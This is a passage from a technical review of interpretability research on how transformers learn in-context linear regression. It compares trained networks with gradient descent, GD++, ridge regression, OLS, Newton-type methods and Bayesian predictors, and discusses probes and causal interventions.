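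A recurrent network with ten repetitions also matched GD++ but performed worse than the five-layer network, so separate weights per layer help. Von Oswald and colleagues found that even a 12-layer network with four heads per layer and MLPs closely resembled GD++.

### What a fitted match proves

These comparisons raise a concern because the researchers turned to GD++ after plain gradient descent did not fit. GD++ is more flexible and includes plain gradient descent as the special case γ = 0, so it was bound to fit at least as well.

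Ten numbers are too few for flexibility alone to explain the result. The five-layer network's weight products have 1,210 entries, and its induced weight vector has ten coordinates in each of thousands of test contexts. Ten numbers could not reproduce all these values unless the network had a simple structure.

A more serious problem is that the five-layer network is very accurate, and on noiseless data any two accurate predictors agree, whatever algorithms they run. Near-perfect agreement is therefore weak evidence for GD++ when the loss is near zero. The two-step network provides better evidence because two layers of this kind leave roughly a fifth or more of the error, so different algorithms can still give different predictions.

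For deep networks, tests on unfamiliar inputs and tests of the weights are more informative, and the five-layer match was weaker in these tests. But the failed weight average does not refute GD++. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that scalings in different layers can influence each other, so two networks could compute the same function with weights that their correction does not align. In their tests of deeper networks on unfamiliar inputs, they also clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 after every layer, in both the trained model and GD++, which limits how much the two can differ.

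### Critical points for L layers

Ahn and colleagues approached the same question through the training loss. They drew inputs from N(0, Σ) and task vectors from N(0, Σ⁻¹), and restricted each layer ℓ to two matrices. $A_\ell$ sets the preconditioner of the gradient step and $B_\ell$ controls the change to the inputs. The candidate solutions have

$$A_\ell=a_\ell\,\Sigma^{-1},\qquad B_\ell=b_\ell\,I,$$

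with two free numbers per layer. When Σ is the identity, this is GD++. They proved for any number of layers that this family contains points where the gradient of the training loss is as small as one likes. The proof uses the symmetry of the data to show that, from any point in the family, one can move within it and lower the loss at least as fast as by following the full gradient.

This result is much weaker than the single-layer theorems. A point with almost no gradient need not be a minimum, and the family may contain no point where the gradient is exactly zero. Ahn and colleagues also proved that the loss can have several critical points, but did not show that they all correspond to similar algorithms. The restriction to $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ also rules out in advance any layer that uses the labels to change the inputs. With $B_\ell=0$, every network in the class takes preconditioned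 gradient steps, so the theorem can only show which preconditioner is favoured.

Their experiments suggest that training reaches this family. They trained a three-layer network on five-dimensional inputs whose covariance had eigenvalues between 0.0625 and 1, and repeated the run with five random rotations. The loss fell close to zero, every $A_\ell$ approached a multiple of Σ⁻¹, and the two $B_\ell$ that affect the prediction approached multiples of the identity. The step sizes grew from layer to layer, which fits GD++ because larger steps are safe once the inputs are better conditioned.

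Sharing weights between layers changes the best solution. *Context Collapse* studies two layers that share a preconditioner and leave the inputs unchanged, using two-dimensional Gaussian inputs. The best preconditioner only rescales the gradient when there are fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it when there are 15 or more.

The two-example context shows how a rotation can help. Two equal plain steps of size 0.4 reach w = (0.64, 0.64). With the preconditioner

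$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&-0.3\\0.3&0.4\end{pmatrix},$$

the first step goes to (−0.8, 1.9), which looks like a mistake, and the second lands exactly on (1, 1). The rotation mixes the fast and the slow direction, so that two identical steps can do the work of two different ones. Even within the class of preconditioned gradient descent, then, the best algorithm for a given architecture may look quite unlike the textbook version.

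### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, worked in the opposite direction. Instead of fitting a candidate algorithm to a network's predictions, they simplified trained weights until an update rule remained. Their task was to fill in a missing block of a low-rank matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}A&C\\B&?\end{pmatrix}$$

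Linear regression is the special case where the missing block is a single number. The columns of A are then the context inputs, B contains their labels and C is the query. In the main experiments, A was 18 × 18 and the missing block was 2 × 2.

The researchers grouped similar weights into shared values, set small weights to zero and checked that performance did not suffer. Pruning eight attention heads per layer to one also made little difference. The remaining weight products were almost diagonal, with only three numbers that varied between layers. The resulting rule reproduced the network's activations layer by layer. Over four layers, the mean squared difference per entry stayed below 0.0006, compared with a variance of about 0.1 for the entries of the input matrix. This match is stronger evidence than agreement between final predictions, because it also covers the intermediate steps.

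Lutz and colleagues named the rule EAGLE. It makes the same predictions as GD++ when the missing block is a single number, but they reject describing it as gradient descent for two reasons. The first, that training never refers to a parameter such as w, is not a strong objection, since Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that every layer of every linear transformer maintains an implicit weight vector for the query. For the same reason, finding such a vector in a linear transformer is no evidence for gradient descent. The second is that the repeated conditioning of A works like the Newton–Schulz method, with the prediction built up alongside. This objection is convincing because the conditioning turns a dependence on κ into a dependence on log κ. Each label update is still a gradient step, but on data that the previous layers have changed.

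The speed guarantee for EAGLE does not carry over directly to the trained network. EAGLE scales its steps using the largest singular value of each new matrix A, while the network uses a fixed scale suited to the largest singular values typical of a training batch. In the notation used here for GD++, the theorem sets γ to 1/3 and η to 1, both divided by the square of the largest singular value, whereas training produced values of about 1 and 1.9. With γ at 1, the first layer removes the leading singular direction of a matrix whose largest singular value equals the value assumed by the fixed scale.

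### How the training data change the algorithm

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, show that how much depth helps depends on how the inputs vary between contexts. Their simplified network repeats one layer L times and can update only the labels, so it cannot implement GD++. When the inputs have no preferred direction, gradient flow from zero weights produces a network that takes exactly L plain gradient steps, all with the same optimal step size. Depth helps in this case only because contexts are finite, since one step is enough with unlimited examples.

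The same holds for any fixed input covariance Σ, because the network can store Σ⁻¹. As with a single layer, this solution fails when the covariance changes, and extra depth can make the failure worse. Suppose the variance in some direction triples after training. By Bordelon and colleagues' formula for long contexts, a one-layer network's squared error in that direction is then 4 times what it would be if the network always predicted zero. With five layers, it is 1,024 times. When the stretched directions instead rotate randomly from context to context, extra layers reduce the error even if contexts are infinitely long.

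Networks learn a different algorithm when the noise level varies between contexts. Vladymyrov and colleagues drew each context's noise level uniformly between zero and some maximum, so the right ridge penalty also varied, and they did not give the network the noise level. They trained single-head networks of one to seven layers on contexts of 20 ten-dimensional examples, and reported the best of five runs for each depth.

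A network restricted to GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with one fixed penalty for all contexts. Unrestricted networks did much better. With four layers, they beat ridge regression with a standard noise estimate when the maximum noise standard deviation was 4 or more. With five or more layers, they matched or beat ridge regression with a noise estimate that the researchers had tuned separately for each problem. The standard method needed about 100 iterations to converge when it used gradient descent instead of a matrix inverse.

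Restricting all weight matrices to be diagonal hardly changed these results, which makes the mechanism easier to study. Each layer then has four numbers. Two are the η and γ of GD++, up to sign, and the other two respond to noise:

- One multiplies every label entry by a factor that depends on Σy². Noisy labels tend to be larger, so a negative coefficient shrinks the prediction more when there is more noise. Ridge regression does something similar: with 20 examples and unit-variance inputs, it scales the OLS solution by about 0.95 when the noise has standard deviation 1, and by about 0.44 when it is 5.
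- The other adds a label-dependent term to the inputs. In a simplified two-layer calculation, this makes the next gradient step smaller when the OLS residuals are large, which resembles stopping early on noisy data.

Together, the updates also contain a term that accumulates past gradients, as in gradient descent with momentum. None of this appears in a single layer, where the sign symmetry of the data makes Σy² useless. In the experiments, even two-layer networks behaved like GD++ and assumed one intermediate noise level. Adaptation to the noise began with the third layer.

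The full and diagonal networks may not run the same algorithm, despite their similar losses. When Vladymyrov and colleagues trained them on only noise levels 1 and 3, the full network was more accurate at those levels, but the diagonal one did better at levels not used in training.

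## Full transformers compared with textbook predictors

When a network uses linear attention, researchers can compare its weight products with a construction or prune them until an update rule remains. This is much harder in a standard transformer because of its softmax, MLPs and layer normalization. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues therefore treated such a transformer as a black box and asked which textbook predictor gives the same answers.

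They searched over networks with 1 to 16 layers, 1 to 8 attention heads, and widths (the number of entries in each token vector) of 16 to 1,024. The network with the lowest validation loss had 16 layers, 4 heads and a width of 512. Training took 500,000 steps, each on 64 contexts of 40 pairs. In the main experiments, the inputs had eight dimensions, and both the inputs and w came from standard normal distributions.

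### Two measures of agreement

The squared prediction difference between two predictors A and B is

$$\mathrm{SPD}(A,B)=\mathbb{E}_{D,x}\left[(A_D(x)-B_D(x))^2\right],$$

where $A_D$ is the function that A produces from the context D, and x is a new query. The other measure compares induced weight vectors. For one context, Akyürek and colleagues collected a predictor's answers to many queries $x_j$ and fitted a linear model to them:

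$$\hat w_A=\arg\min_w\sum_j\left(A_D(x_j)-w\cdot x_j\right)^2.$$

They then averaged $\|\hat w_A-\hat w_B\|^2$ over contexts. In their results they divide both measures by the dimension.

Comparing weight vectors can reveal differences that comparing predictions misses, as the two-example context shows. Ridge regression with penalty 1 gives the weight vector (0.5, 0.8), and two gradient steps give (0.36, 0.96). The squared difference between their predictions is only 0.0004 for the query (1, 1) but 0.09 for (1, −1), so the two methods would look the same if most test queries lay near (1, 1). The squared distance between the weight vectors is 0.045 whatever the queries are.

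The prediction difference is needed too, because a softmax network's predictions may not be linear in the query. Suppose a predictor gives the ridge prediction plus 0.2 times the product of the query's two coordinates. On standard normal queries, the extra term doesn't affect a linear fit, so the induced weight vector is the same as ridge regression's, but the squared prediction difference is 0.04. When both predictors are linear and the queries are standard normal, the two measures are equal.

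### Noiseless data

Akyürek and colleagues compared the best network with OLS, ridge regression, a single gradient step on the whole context, one pass of gradient descent through the examples one at a time, and nearest-neighbour rules that average the labels of the three closest inputs. On noiseless data, the network was closest to OLS, with a squared difference below 0.01 on both measures for almost any number of examples. By comparison, a predictor that always predicts zero differs from OLS by 0.5 when there are four examples.

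With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the context perfectly. In two dimensions, for example, the single example x = (1, 0) with y = 1 allows any w = (1, b). OLS chooses the shortest vector that fits, which here has b = 0, and the network's predictions consistently agreed with OLS. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that this results from the training distribution. In any direction the context leaves undetermined, the hidden vector's component is as likely to be positive as negative, so zero is the best guess for it.

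This match is weaker evidence about the algorithm than it may seem. Gradient descent starting from zero keeps the weights in the span of the inputs, so with enough steps it also reaches the shortest solution. Iterative Newton does too, from the starting point that Fu and colleagues use. The gradient-descent baselines in this comparison made only one step or one pass, so their poor fit rules out a network that stops after a single step, but not one that takes many.

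There is also a small sign that the network does not compute OLS exactly. OLS predictions are linear in the query from the first example on, but Akyürek and colleagues report in an appendix that the network's predictions became linear only gradually, as the number of examples approached the input dimension.

### Noisy labels and Bayes' rule

Noise makes the comparison sharper, because the best predictor then depends on how noisy the labels are. Suppose the entries of w have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², both normal with mean zero. By Bayes' rule, the density of w given the context is proportional to the density of the labels given w, times the density of w before any data:

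$$p(w\mid D)\;\propto\;\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|w\|^2\right).$$

Multiplying the exponent by −2σ² gives

$$\sum_i(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\|w\|^2,$$

which is the ridge objective with penalty λ = σ²/τ². The ridge solution is therefore the most probable w. Because the exponent is quadratic in w, this distribution (the posterior) is normal, and its most probable vector is also its mean. The mean is the right target for a network trained on squared error, since any other guess adds its squared distance from the mean to the expected loss.

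The same derivation works for other normal priors. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) carries it out for a prior with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ and obtains

$$\left(\frac{S}{\sigma^2}+\Sigma_0^{-1}\right)^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2}+\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0\right),$$

an average of the data and the prior mean in which each counts according to its precision. In the two-example context with σ = τ and prior mean zero, this gives (0.5, 0.8). The example with the longer input carries four times as much information about its coordinate, so that coordinate shrinks less.

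Akyürek and colleagues tested the prediction with five combinations of σ and τ. Each row of the table gives the squared differences between the network's predictions and those of five candidate predictors, averaged over contexts with too few examples to determine w. Values are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| σ and τ | σ²/τ² | OLS | Ridge 1/16 | Ridge 1/9 | Ridge 1/4 | Ridge 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
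| 0 and 1 | 0 | **1.3** | 11 | 35 | 169 | 483 |
| 0.25 and 1 | 1/16 | 13 | **3.3** | 9.7 | 86 | 309 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 1/9 | 40 | 11 | **3.9** | 44 | 221 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 1/4 | 151 | 82 | 45 | **3.3** | 75 |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | 4/9 | 413 | 292 | 215 | 68 | **6.1** |

In every row the best fit is the penalty that Bayes' rule prescribes, by a factor of about 3 to 14 over the runner-up. The last three rows are the most telling. The noise is the same in all of them and only the spread of the hidden vectors changes, yet the best-fitting penalty moves from 1/9 to 4/9. So the network's shrinkage reflects the distribution of tasks as well as the noise. (For Gaussian data in eight dimensions, the gaps between these predictors should be larger than the table's, so the published numbers probably include some further normalization. The order within a row would not depend on it.)

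### Newer comparisons with the Bayesian answer

A stronger test uses tasks for which the Bayesian answer is no longer ridge regression. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on a mixture of tasks in five dimensions. Half of the contexts were ordinary linear regression. The other half applied tanh to each input coordinate before taking the dot product with the hidden vector w. Each entry of w varied around 3 for the linear tasks and around −3 for the others.

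The best predictor computes the Bayesian answer for each of the two kinds of task and averages them, weighted by how probable each kind is given the context. On 1,000 test prompts, the model's mean squared distance from this predictor was below 0.01. The regression coefficients that Wakayama and Suzuki recovered from the model's outputs also behaved like the Bayesian ones. After three or four examples, the model did almost as well as a predictor given the kind of task in advance.

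The match was looser with three kinds of task. After five examples at the lowest noise level, the transformer's error was 0.156, compared with 0.109 for the Bayesian average. At the highest noise level, the errors were 0.338 and 0.317.

An earlier paper, *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023), also compared a transformer with the posterior mean on regression mixtures. The two responded similarly to changes in the hidden vectors, though the transformer was more sensitive to rescaled inputs. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu et al., 2025) likewise found that transformers approximate the Bayes-optimal estimator in five dimensions.

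Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) disagree with the OLS reading in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They trained a GPT-2-style model on noiseless 20-dimensional tasks with 40 pairs. Even on prompts like those in training, the model's error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of OLS, and the model failed on inputs outside the subspace used in training. Matching OLS's error is a strict standard, because OLS on noiseless data with enough examples is wrong only by rounding error. The gap is therefore evidence against an exact least-squares calculation, but not against an iterative method that stops after a limited number of steps, since such a method also leaves some error.

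### Why an optimal answer leaves the steps open

Wakayama and Suzuki's analysis rests on an identity that makes the limits of all these comparisons clear. Fix a context and a query, and let m and v be the mean and variance of the correct answer under the posterior. A network that answers M then has the expected squared error

$$(M-m)^2+v.$$

Because v does not depend on the network, training can lower the loss only by moving M toward m, and every method of computing m gives the same loss. If two networks both reach m, comparing their outputs on the training distribution cannot distinguish them, however many queries are used.

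The match is still a finding, because the identity does not guarantee that training reaches m or that the network is large enough to compute it. The match is also specific to Gaussian tasks. If the weight vectors came from a short fixed list, for example, m would be different.

In Wakayama and Suzuki's proof, a simplified transformer reaches the optimal answer by an unfamiliar route, without solving a least-squares problem or following a gradient. Its attention weights are all equal. The transformer turns each example into a set of features, averages them over the context, and passes the average and the query to a further small network. The features act as the soft bins of a histogram over possible pairs (x, y), and the small network interpolates the Bayesian answer from the histogram.

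A trained GPT-2 model is unlikely to work this way. For eight-dimensional inputs, the part of the error bound that depends on the number of features falls at best as $m^{-2/9}$, so reducing it tenfold takes more than 30,000 times as many features. The construction still shows that an optimal output can come from computations quite unlike any in the list of candidates.

Small transformers trained to fit straight lines are a more realistic example. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) argues that such a transformer mainly learns the closed-form calculation rather than steps of gradient descent. Fitting a straight line requires only a ratio of sums, not a large matrix inverse. Akyürek and colleagues had already shown that layer normalization can perform division. If one large entry c dominates a token, the token's standard deviation is proportional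 to c, so normalizing the token divides its other entries by a multiple of c.

Akyürek and colleagues say their behavioural experiments don't show how the network arrives at its answers, so they also examined its hidden states. Liu et al. say it is still unclear whether claims about learned algorithms in simplified models apply to standard transformers, partly because the architectures differ.

### Depth and width

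Networks too small to reach the optimal answer are more informative, because different algorithms fall short of it in different ways. Akyürek and colleagues varied the networks' depth on noiseless data and tuned the other settings for each depth. They averaged the differences between the networks' predictions and those of the textbook algorithms over contexts with fewer examples than dimensions, where the algorithms disagree most.

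| Layers | Closest predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | one gradient step, though the fit is poor in absolute terms |
| 2 to 4 | ridge regression |
| 8 or more | OLS |

They call these changes algorithmic phase transitions. The labels had no noise, so ridge regression was not optimal here, and the networks with two to four layers were therefore not simply Bayesian.

The one-layer result is weaker than it looks. The gradient baselines used step sizes of 0.01 and 0.02 on a loss without the factor ½, which corresponds to η = 0.02 and 0.04. For four noiseless examples in eight dimensions, the best single step is η = 1/13, or about 0.077. A network that took this step would differ from the larger baseline by 0.07 on the normalized scale. A network that had learned nothing and always answered zero would also count as closest to one gradient step, because it would differ from the smaller baseline by only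 0.02 and from OLS by 0.5.

A single layer also could not run the linear-attention construction directly, because this transformer received each x and its y as separate tokens and had no earlier layer to combine them.

The later regimes do not require a change of algorithm either. As gradient descent takes more steps, its solution passes close to that of ridge regression before converging to OLS. In the two-example context, four steps with η = 0.2 reach (0.59, 1.00), while ridge regression with penalty 0.5, one of the candidates in the depth experiment, gives (0.67, 0.89). The squared distance from the four-step solution is 0.018 to ridge regression, 0.17 to OLS and 0.19 to a single step of the same size. A network that took four gradient steps would therefore have fallen in the ridge category. If the candidates had included several steps of gradient descent or Newton's method, the same networks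 might have received different labels.

Width gives a more direct hint about the mechanism. Networks could make ridge-like predictions with a width of 16 for eight-dimensional inputs and 32 for 16-dimensional inputs. The Sherman–Morrison construction needs a width on the order of d² because it stores a d × d matrix in each token. For eight-dimensional inputs, that matrix has 64 entries. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the trained networks use their space more efficiently than the construction does. In a further search over input dimensions from 1 to 20, a single head was always enough for predictions closer to OLS than to ridge regression with penalty 0.1, while the required depth and width rose in jumps.

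How much depth helps also depends on the tasks. Bordelon and colleagues showed for linear attention that, when inputs have no preferred direction, extra layers help only if contexts are limited. The depth experiment used only short contexts. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, find the same for Gaussian task vectors and give a reason that does not involve gradient descent. They regard each layer as taking a few measurements of w from the context. With a Gaussian prior, the remaining uncertainty depends on which directions the network has measured, but not on the results. The network therefore gains nothing by waiting for one result before choosing the next measurement, so in very long contexts a single layer can take all the measurements at once.

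This changes when the hidden vectors have a branching structure. Raj and Reddy assigned one coordinate to each node of a binary tree and built w only from the nodes along one path from the root to a leaf, so a tree with seven internal nodes has three on each path. A deep network can find the right branch in one layer and measure only along that branch in the next, while a one-layer network has to choose its measurements in advance. Raj and Reddy trained linear-attention networks with MLPs on such tasks, and the results matched these predictions. They also replaced attention keys with those from another context, and the effects confirmed that intermediate results affect what later layers read. Although these networks were trained on squared error like the others, their layers search through the tree.

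## Decoding weight vectors from hidden states

Researchers compute the induced weight vector from a network's predictions alone, so even a network that never represents a weight vector internally has one. To test whether a trained transformer holds such a vector in its activations, Akyürek and colleagues used probes, which are small models trained to predict a chosen quantity from the hidden states of a frozen network.

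### How the probe works

For these experiments, Akyürek and colleagues used four-dimensional regression and chose two targets. The first was the moment vector $X^\top y$, the sum of all inputs, each multiplied by its label. The second was the OLS weight vector. In the earlier two-example context, these targets would be (1, 4) and (1, 1).

The probe starts from a learned score for each of the 80 token positions (40 inputs and 40 labels). A softmax turns the scores s into weights α that sum to one. The scores do not depend on the context, so the probe uses the same positions every time. It then applies a learned matrix W to the hidden states $h_t$ of one layer, averages the results with these weights, and passes the average to a read-out f:

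$$\hat v=f\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,W h_t\Big),\qquad \alpha=\mathrm{softmax}(s).$$

The read-out is either linear or a two-layer MLP with 512 hidden units. Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of target, layer and number of examples, so one probe estimates w after three examples and another after four. The probe's error on new contexts measures how well the layer encodes the target, and the weights α show which tokens encode it.

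The moment vector became readable around layer 7 and the OLS weights around layer 12. The MLP read-out decoded both better than the linear one. A linear read-out would be enough for the paper's own constructions, so the trained network seems to store these quantities in some other form.

The probes read mainly from the label token of the latest example. Once there were more than four examples, they weighted the later label tokens evenly. This makes sense for the weight vector w, because four noiseless examples determine it and every later label token can hold the same answer. The even weighting is harder to explain for $X^\top y$, which changes with every example.

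### What the order suggests

The order in which these quantities appear fits a calculation that first computes $X^\top y$ and then corrects it for how the inputs are distributed. But gradient descent, ridge regression and iterative Newton all build their weight vectors from $X^\top y$, so finding it in the hidden states doesn't show which of them the transformer uses.

The two targets are also similar. For standard normal inputs, S is roughly n times the identity, so $X^\top y$ is roughly n times w. When rescaled, the moment vector is the single gradient step described earlier, which in four dimensions accounts for 44% of the variance in w after four examples and 89% after 40. In long contexts, a probe can therefore recover w fairly well from the moment vector alone, and only accuracy beyond that level is evidence that the hidden states encode a weight vector.

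Failing to find w would not have ruled out gradient descent either, since the construction of von Oswald and colleagues never stores it.

### Could the probe do the regression itself?

The context contains everything needed to calculate w, and the residual stream can carry the raw examples through many layers. A strong enough probe could therefore calculate w from the hidden states of a network that never computes it.

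Akyürek and colleagues checked this by applying the probes to the input layer, where they did poorly. This shows that the probe needs the transformer to do some of the computation, but the probe's design almost guarantees that result. Computing $X^\top y$ requires multiplying each input by its own label before adding. The probe adds first, while inputs and labels are still in separate tokens. In the two-example context, swapping the two labels changes $X^\top y$ from (1, 4) to (2, 2), but a probe that weights both examples equally would get the same average either way.

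The input-layer baseline is less informative about later layers. Once the network has computed the product of x and y within each token, the probe can obtain the sum by averaging. The MLP read-out could do even more of the computation. In four dimensions, the OLS weights depend on only 14 numbers: the four entries of $X^\top y$ and the ten distinct entries of S. An MLP with 512 hidden units could plausibly learn to approximate w from these. The probe's success at layer 12 might then mean only that the network has gathered both sets of numbers by that layer.

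For the other check, Akyürek and colleagues probed a control network trained only on tasks with w = (1, 1, 1, 1), which could predict each label by adding up the input's four coordinates. When they gave it contexts with random weight vectors, the probes' errors were significantly larger than for the original network. So transformers do not automatically make these quantities readable, and training on varying tasks matters. But the control network did not need the labels in its context, so this result does not distinguish a network that computes w from one that only combines the examples in some convenient way.

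Researchers can also restrict the probe to a linear read-out, which cannot multiply two hidden quantities or invert a matrix. Its success is therefore easier to attribute to the network. Here, however, the linear probes were less accurate, and the best evidence for a weight vector comes from a nonlinear probe that could have done most of the computation itself.

In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) found another problem, which affects simple probes too. They tried to read the coefficients α and β of z = αx + βy from the activations of TabPFN v2, a transformer for tabular data trained on many kinds of synthetic tables. When they pooled activations from separate datasets, each with its own coefficients, the probe fitted poorly even on its training data. When they instead merged the datasets into a single context, with an extra column marking which pair of coefficients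 applied, the probes worked well, and their performance rose sharply at layer 6.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the successful probes probably recognized signatures of each dataset instead of decoding the coefficients. The 2022 probes could not use this shortcut because every context had a new random w. In the TabPFN experiment, adding hidden layers to the probe lowered its score, which Gupta and colleagues take as evidence that the model encodes the coefficients linearly. But a probe with hidden layers can also represent any linear map, so the drop more likely reflects overfitting or difficult training.

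### Decoding is not use

Even an accurate linear probe can point in a direction that the network ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens. Take a principal direction of the activations with variance σ² and covariance c with the target. A ridge probe with penalty λ, fitted on m samples, gives this direction the weight

$$\frac{c}{\sigma^2+\lambda/m}.$$

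Without a penalty, the denominator is close to zero for directions that barely vary, so a tiny chance covariance can produce a huge weight.

Emneby and colleagues used probes to decode people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model, and then edited the activations along each probe's direction. The unpenalized probe decoded more accurately, with an error of 0.07 against 0.25 for a ridge probe. But edits along its direction left the output error at 13.7, the same as with no edit, while edits along the ridge probe's direction reduced it to 7.1. They had chosen the ridge penalty based on how well the edits worked. The same thing happened in a small transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model. Neither network was trained on regression, but the algebra applies to any linear probe.

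To show that a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity and watch the output. In activation patching, they replace an activation with one from another input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists variants that insert an average, zeros or noise instead. Researchers can also subtract the hidden state's component along the decoded directions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) compares this with removing the same number of random directions, since any damage to the hidden state may hurt performance somewhat.

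For regression, a clean test would shift the decoded weight vector by some δ and check whether the prediction for every query x changes by δ·x. Success would show that the network applies this vector to its queries, but not how it computed the vector. To tell the algorithms apart, researchers would need to edit quantities that only some of them use, such as the running estimate of the inverse in Newton's method.

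### Interventions on regression transformers

Causal tests on transformers trained for regression are few, and none of those described here performs the clean test in several dimensions.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on y = wx, where w is a single number rather than a vector. The networks had one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 entries. Larger networks usually encoded w, often linearly, while many small ones did not encode it at all. The researchers then fitted a map from w and w² to the hidden state and used it to edit the hidden states so that they encoded w = 0.5 in every context. Dividing the network's prediction by x shows which w it applied.

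| Result of writing in w = 0.5 | Networks |
|---|---|
| Worked | 4 |
| Partly worked, linear encoding | 3 |
| Partly worked, nonlinear encoding | 2 |
| Failed | 16 |

In networks that encoded w², the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected, since they have the same square. These predictable errors are good evidence that the edit changed something the network uses.

The failures are harder to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a network can solve the task without w. After one example, it could multiply y₁ by x₂/x₁. But if a network has no clear encoding of w, or the fitted map misses that encoding, the edit may have changed the wrong part of the hidden state.

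Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a three-layer GPT-2 model on six-dimensional regression, with a placeholder token at the start of each prompt. After running a prompt with examples, they copied the activation from a label token into the placeholder position of a prompt that contained only a query. The network then predicted with a squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for chance. This shows, without a fitted probe, that a single activation carries information about the task that the network can use.

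How much information the copied activation carries depends on the tasks. The weight vectors came from six clusters, each centred on one coordinate's unit vector. The chance level of 1.2 is consistent with a standard deviation of ¼ per coordinate within each cluster. The paper gives ¼ as the variance, but that would put chance at about 2.3. If the standard deviation is ¼, a predictor that knew only the cluster would have an error of 0.375, so the copied activation carried more information than the cluster alone but far from enough to recover w exactly.

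Yang and colleagues also tested networks with three to eight layers and found that the encoding was less distinct in the deeper ones. They suggest that deeper networks may approximate the least-squares solution directly in one pass and rely less on a stored description of the task. If so, a transplant that works in a three-layer network is weak evidence about a 16-layer one.

### Weight vector or prediction?

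Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, did intervene on a 16-layer network, again with six-dimensional inputs. In one experiment, they trained the network on only three weight vectors and averaged its hidden states over many contexts for each one to obtain a characteristic direction. They then replaced the corresponding part of the hidden state with a random mixture of the three directions. This moved the predictions toward those of the chosen mixture, cutting the root-mean-square distance from 2.8 to 1.1. The hidden state therefore controls which task the network applies, but a network can choose among three memorized tasks by weighing them against each other, without solving a regression problem.

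In a more relevant experiment, the network was trained on three common tasks 90% of the time and many rare ones the rest of the time, so it also learned to handle new weight vectors from their examples. Yan and colleagues searched for the two directions whose suppression most harmed performance on the rare tasks, excluding directions that encode the common tasks and the current input. The table gives the effects in layers 9 to 12, as a share of the improvement that the context normally brings.

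| Suppressed part of the hidden state | Loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the three common tasks | 83.6% | −1.0% |
| Two directions found by the search | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Suppressing two random directions reduced performance by only 1.9%. The network depends on the two directions it uses for new tasks, but they do not seem to hold a weight vector. Yan and colleagues regressed the activity along them on several candidate quantities. The ridge weight vector ŵ explained almost none of the variance in any layer, while the ridge prediction x·ŵ explained up to 76% at layer 9 and 83% at layer 12.

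This does not show that the network lacks a weight vector. Two directions are too few to hold six independent numbers, and the researchers read them at the input tokens, where the network makes its predictions. In the 2022 probes and the transplants by Yang and colleagues, information about the task appeared mainly at the label tokens. The intervention also subtracts twice the chosen component, which reverses its sign instead of removing it, so plain removal might do less damage. The size of the effect is uncertain too, since an appendix gives 130% to 175% for the same layers. The contrast with random directions is still informative, because they received the same treatment.

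A much smaller linear-attention network that fits straight lines also contains a prediction. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* reports that a single number in the network's second layer had a correlation of −0.994 with the least-squares prediction over 1,000 new prompts. The researchers read this number directly, so no probe could have done the calculation. It differed slightly from the exact solution. In their regression analysis, the coefficient of the slope term was about 8% smaller than that of the mean label. Every accurate network has to form its prediction somewhere, so finding x·ŵ or its straight-line equivalent is compatible with all the candidate algorithms.

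In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) built networks that must summarize the examples in a short vector, because the query cannot attend to them directly. Across their tasks, these networks often extracted the right hidden variables, which for linear regression are the weights. Yet on regression queries with three times the usual spread, they did no better than standard transformers. Replacing the learned prediction step with the true formula improved the results considerably, so the networks were using the extracted variables poorly. A network can therefore contain a decodable weight vector without correctly multiplying it with the query. Mittal and colleagues also note that a standard transformer may not need a weight vector, because attention can compare the query with the examples directly.

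## Convergence from layer to layer

Algorithms that reach the same answer can approach it at very different speeds. In 2023, Fu and colleagues used this difference to test von Oswald and colleagues' proposal that each layer of a transformer takes one gradient step. They read a prediction from every layer and compared how much the predictions improved per layer with how much textbook algorithms improve per step. The transformer improved far too quickly for one gradient step per layer, and they concluded that its algorithm is closer to iterative Newton.

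### Matching layers to steps

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with eight heads per layer, using the recipe of Garg and colleagues, with 20-dimensional inputs, no label noise and up to 40 examples. The model's prediction is a linear read-out of the last layer's hidden state. They trained a new read-out for each of the 12 layers, keeping all other weights frozen, to get the best linear prediction of the label from each layer's hidden state.

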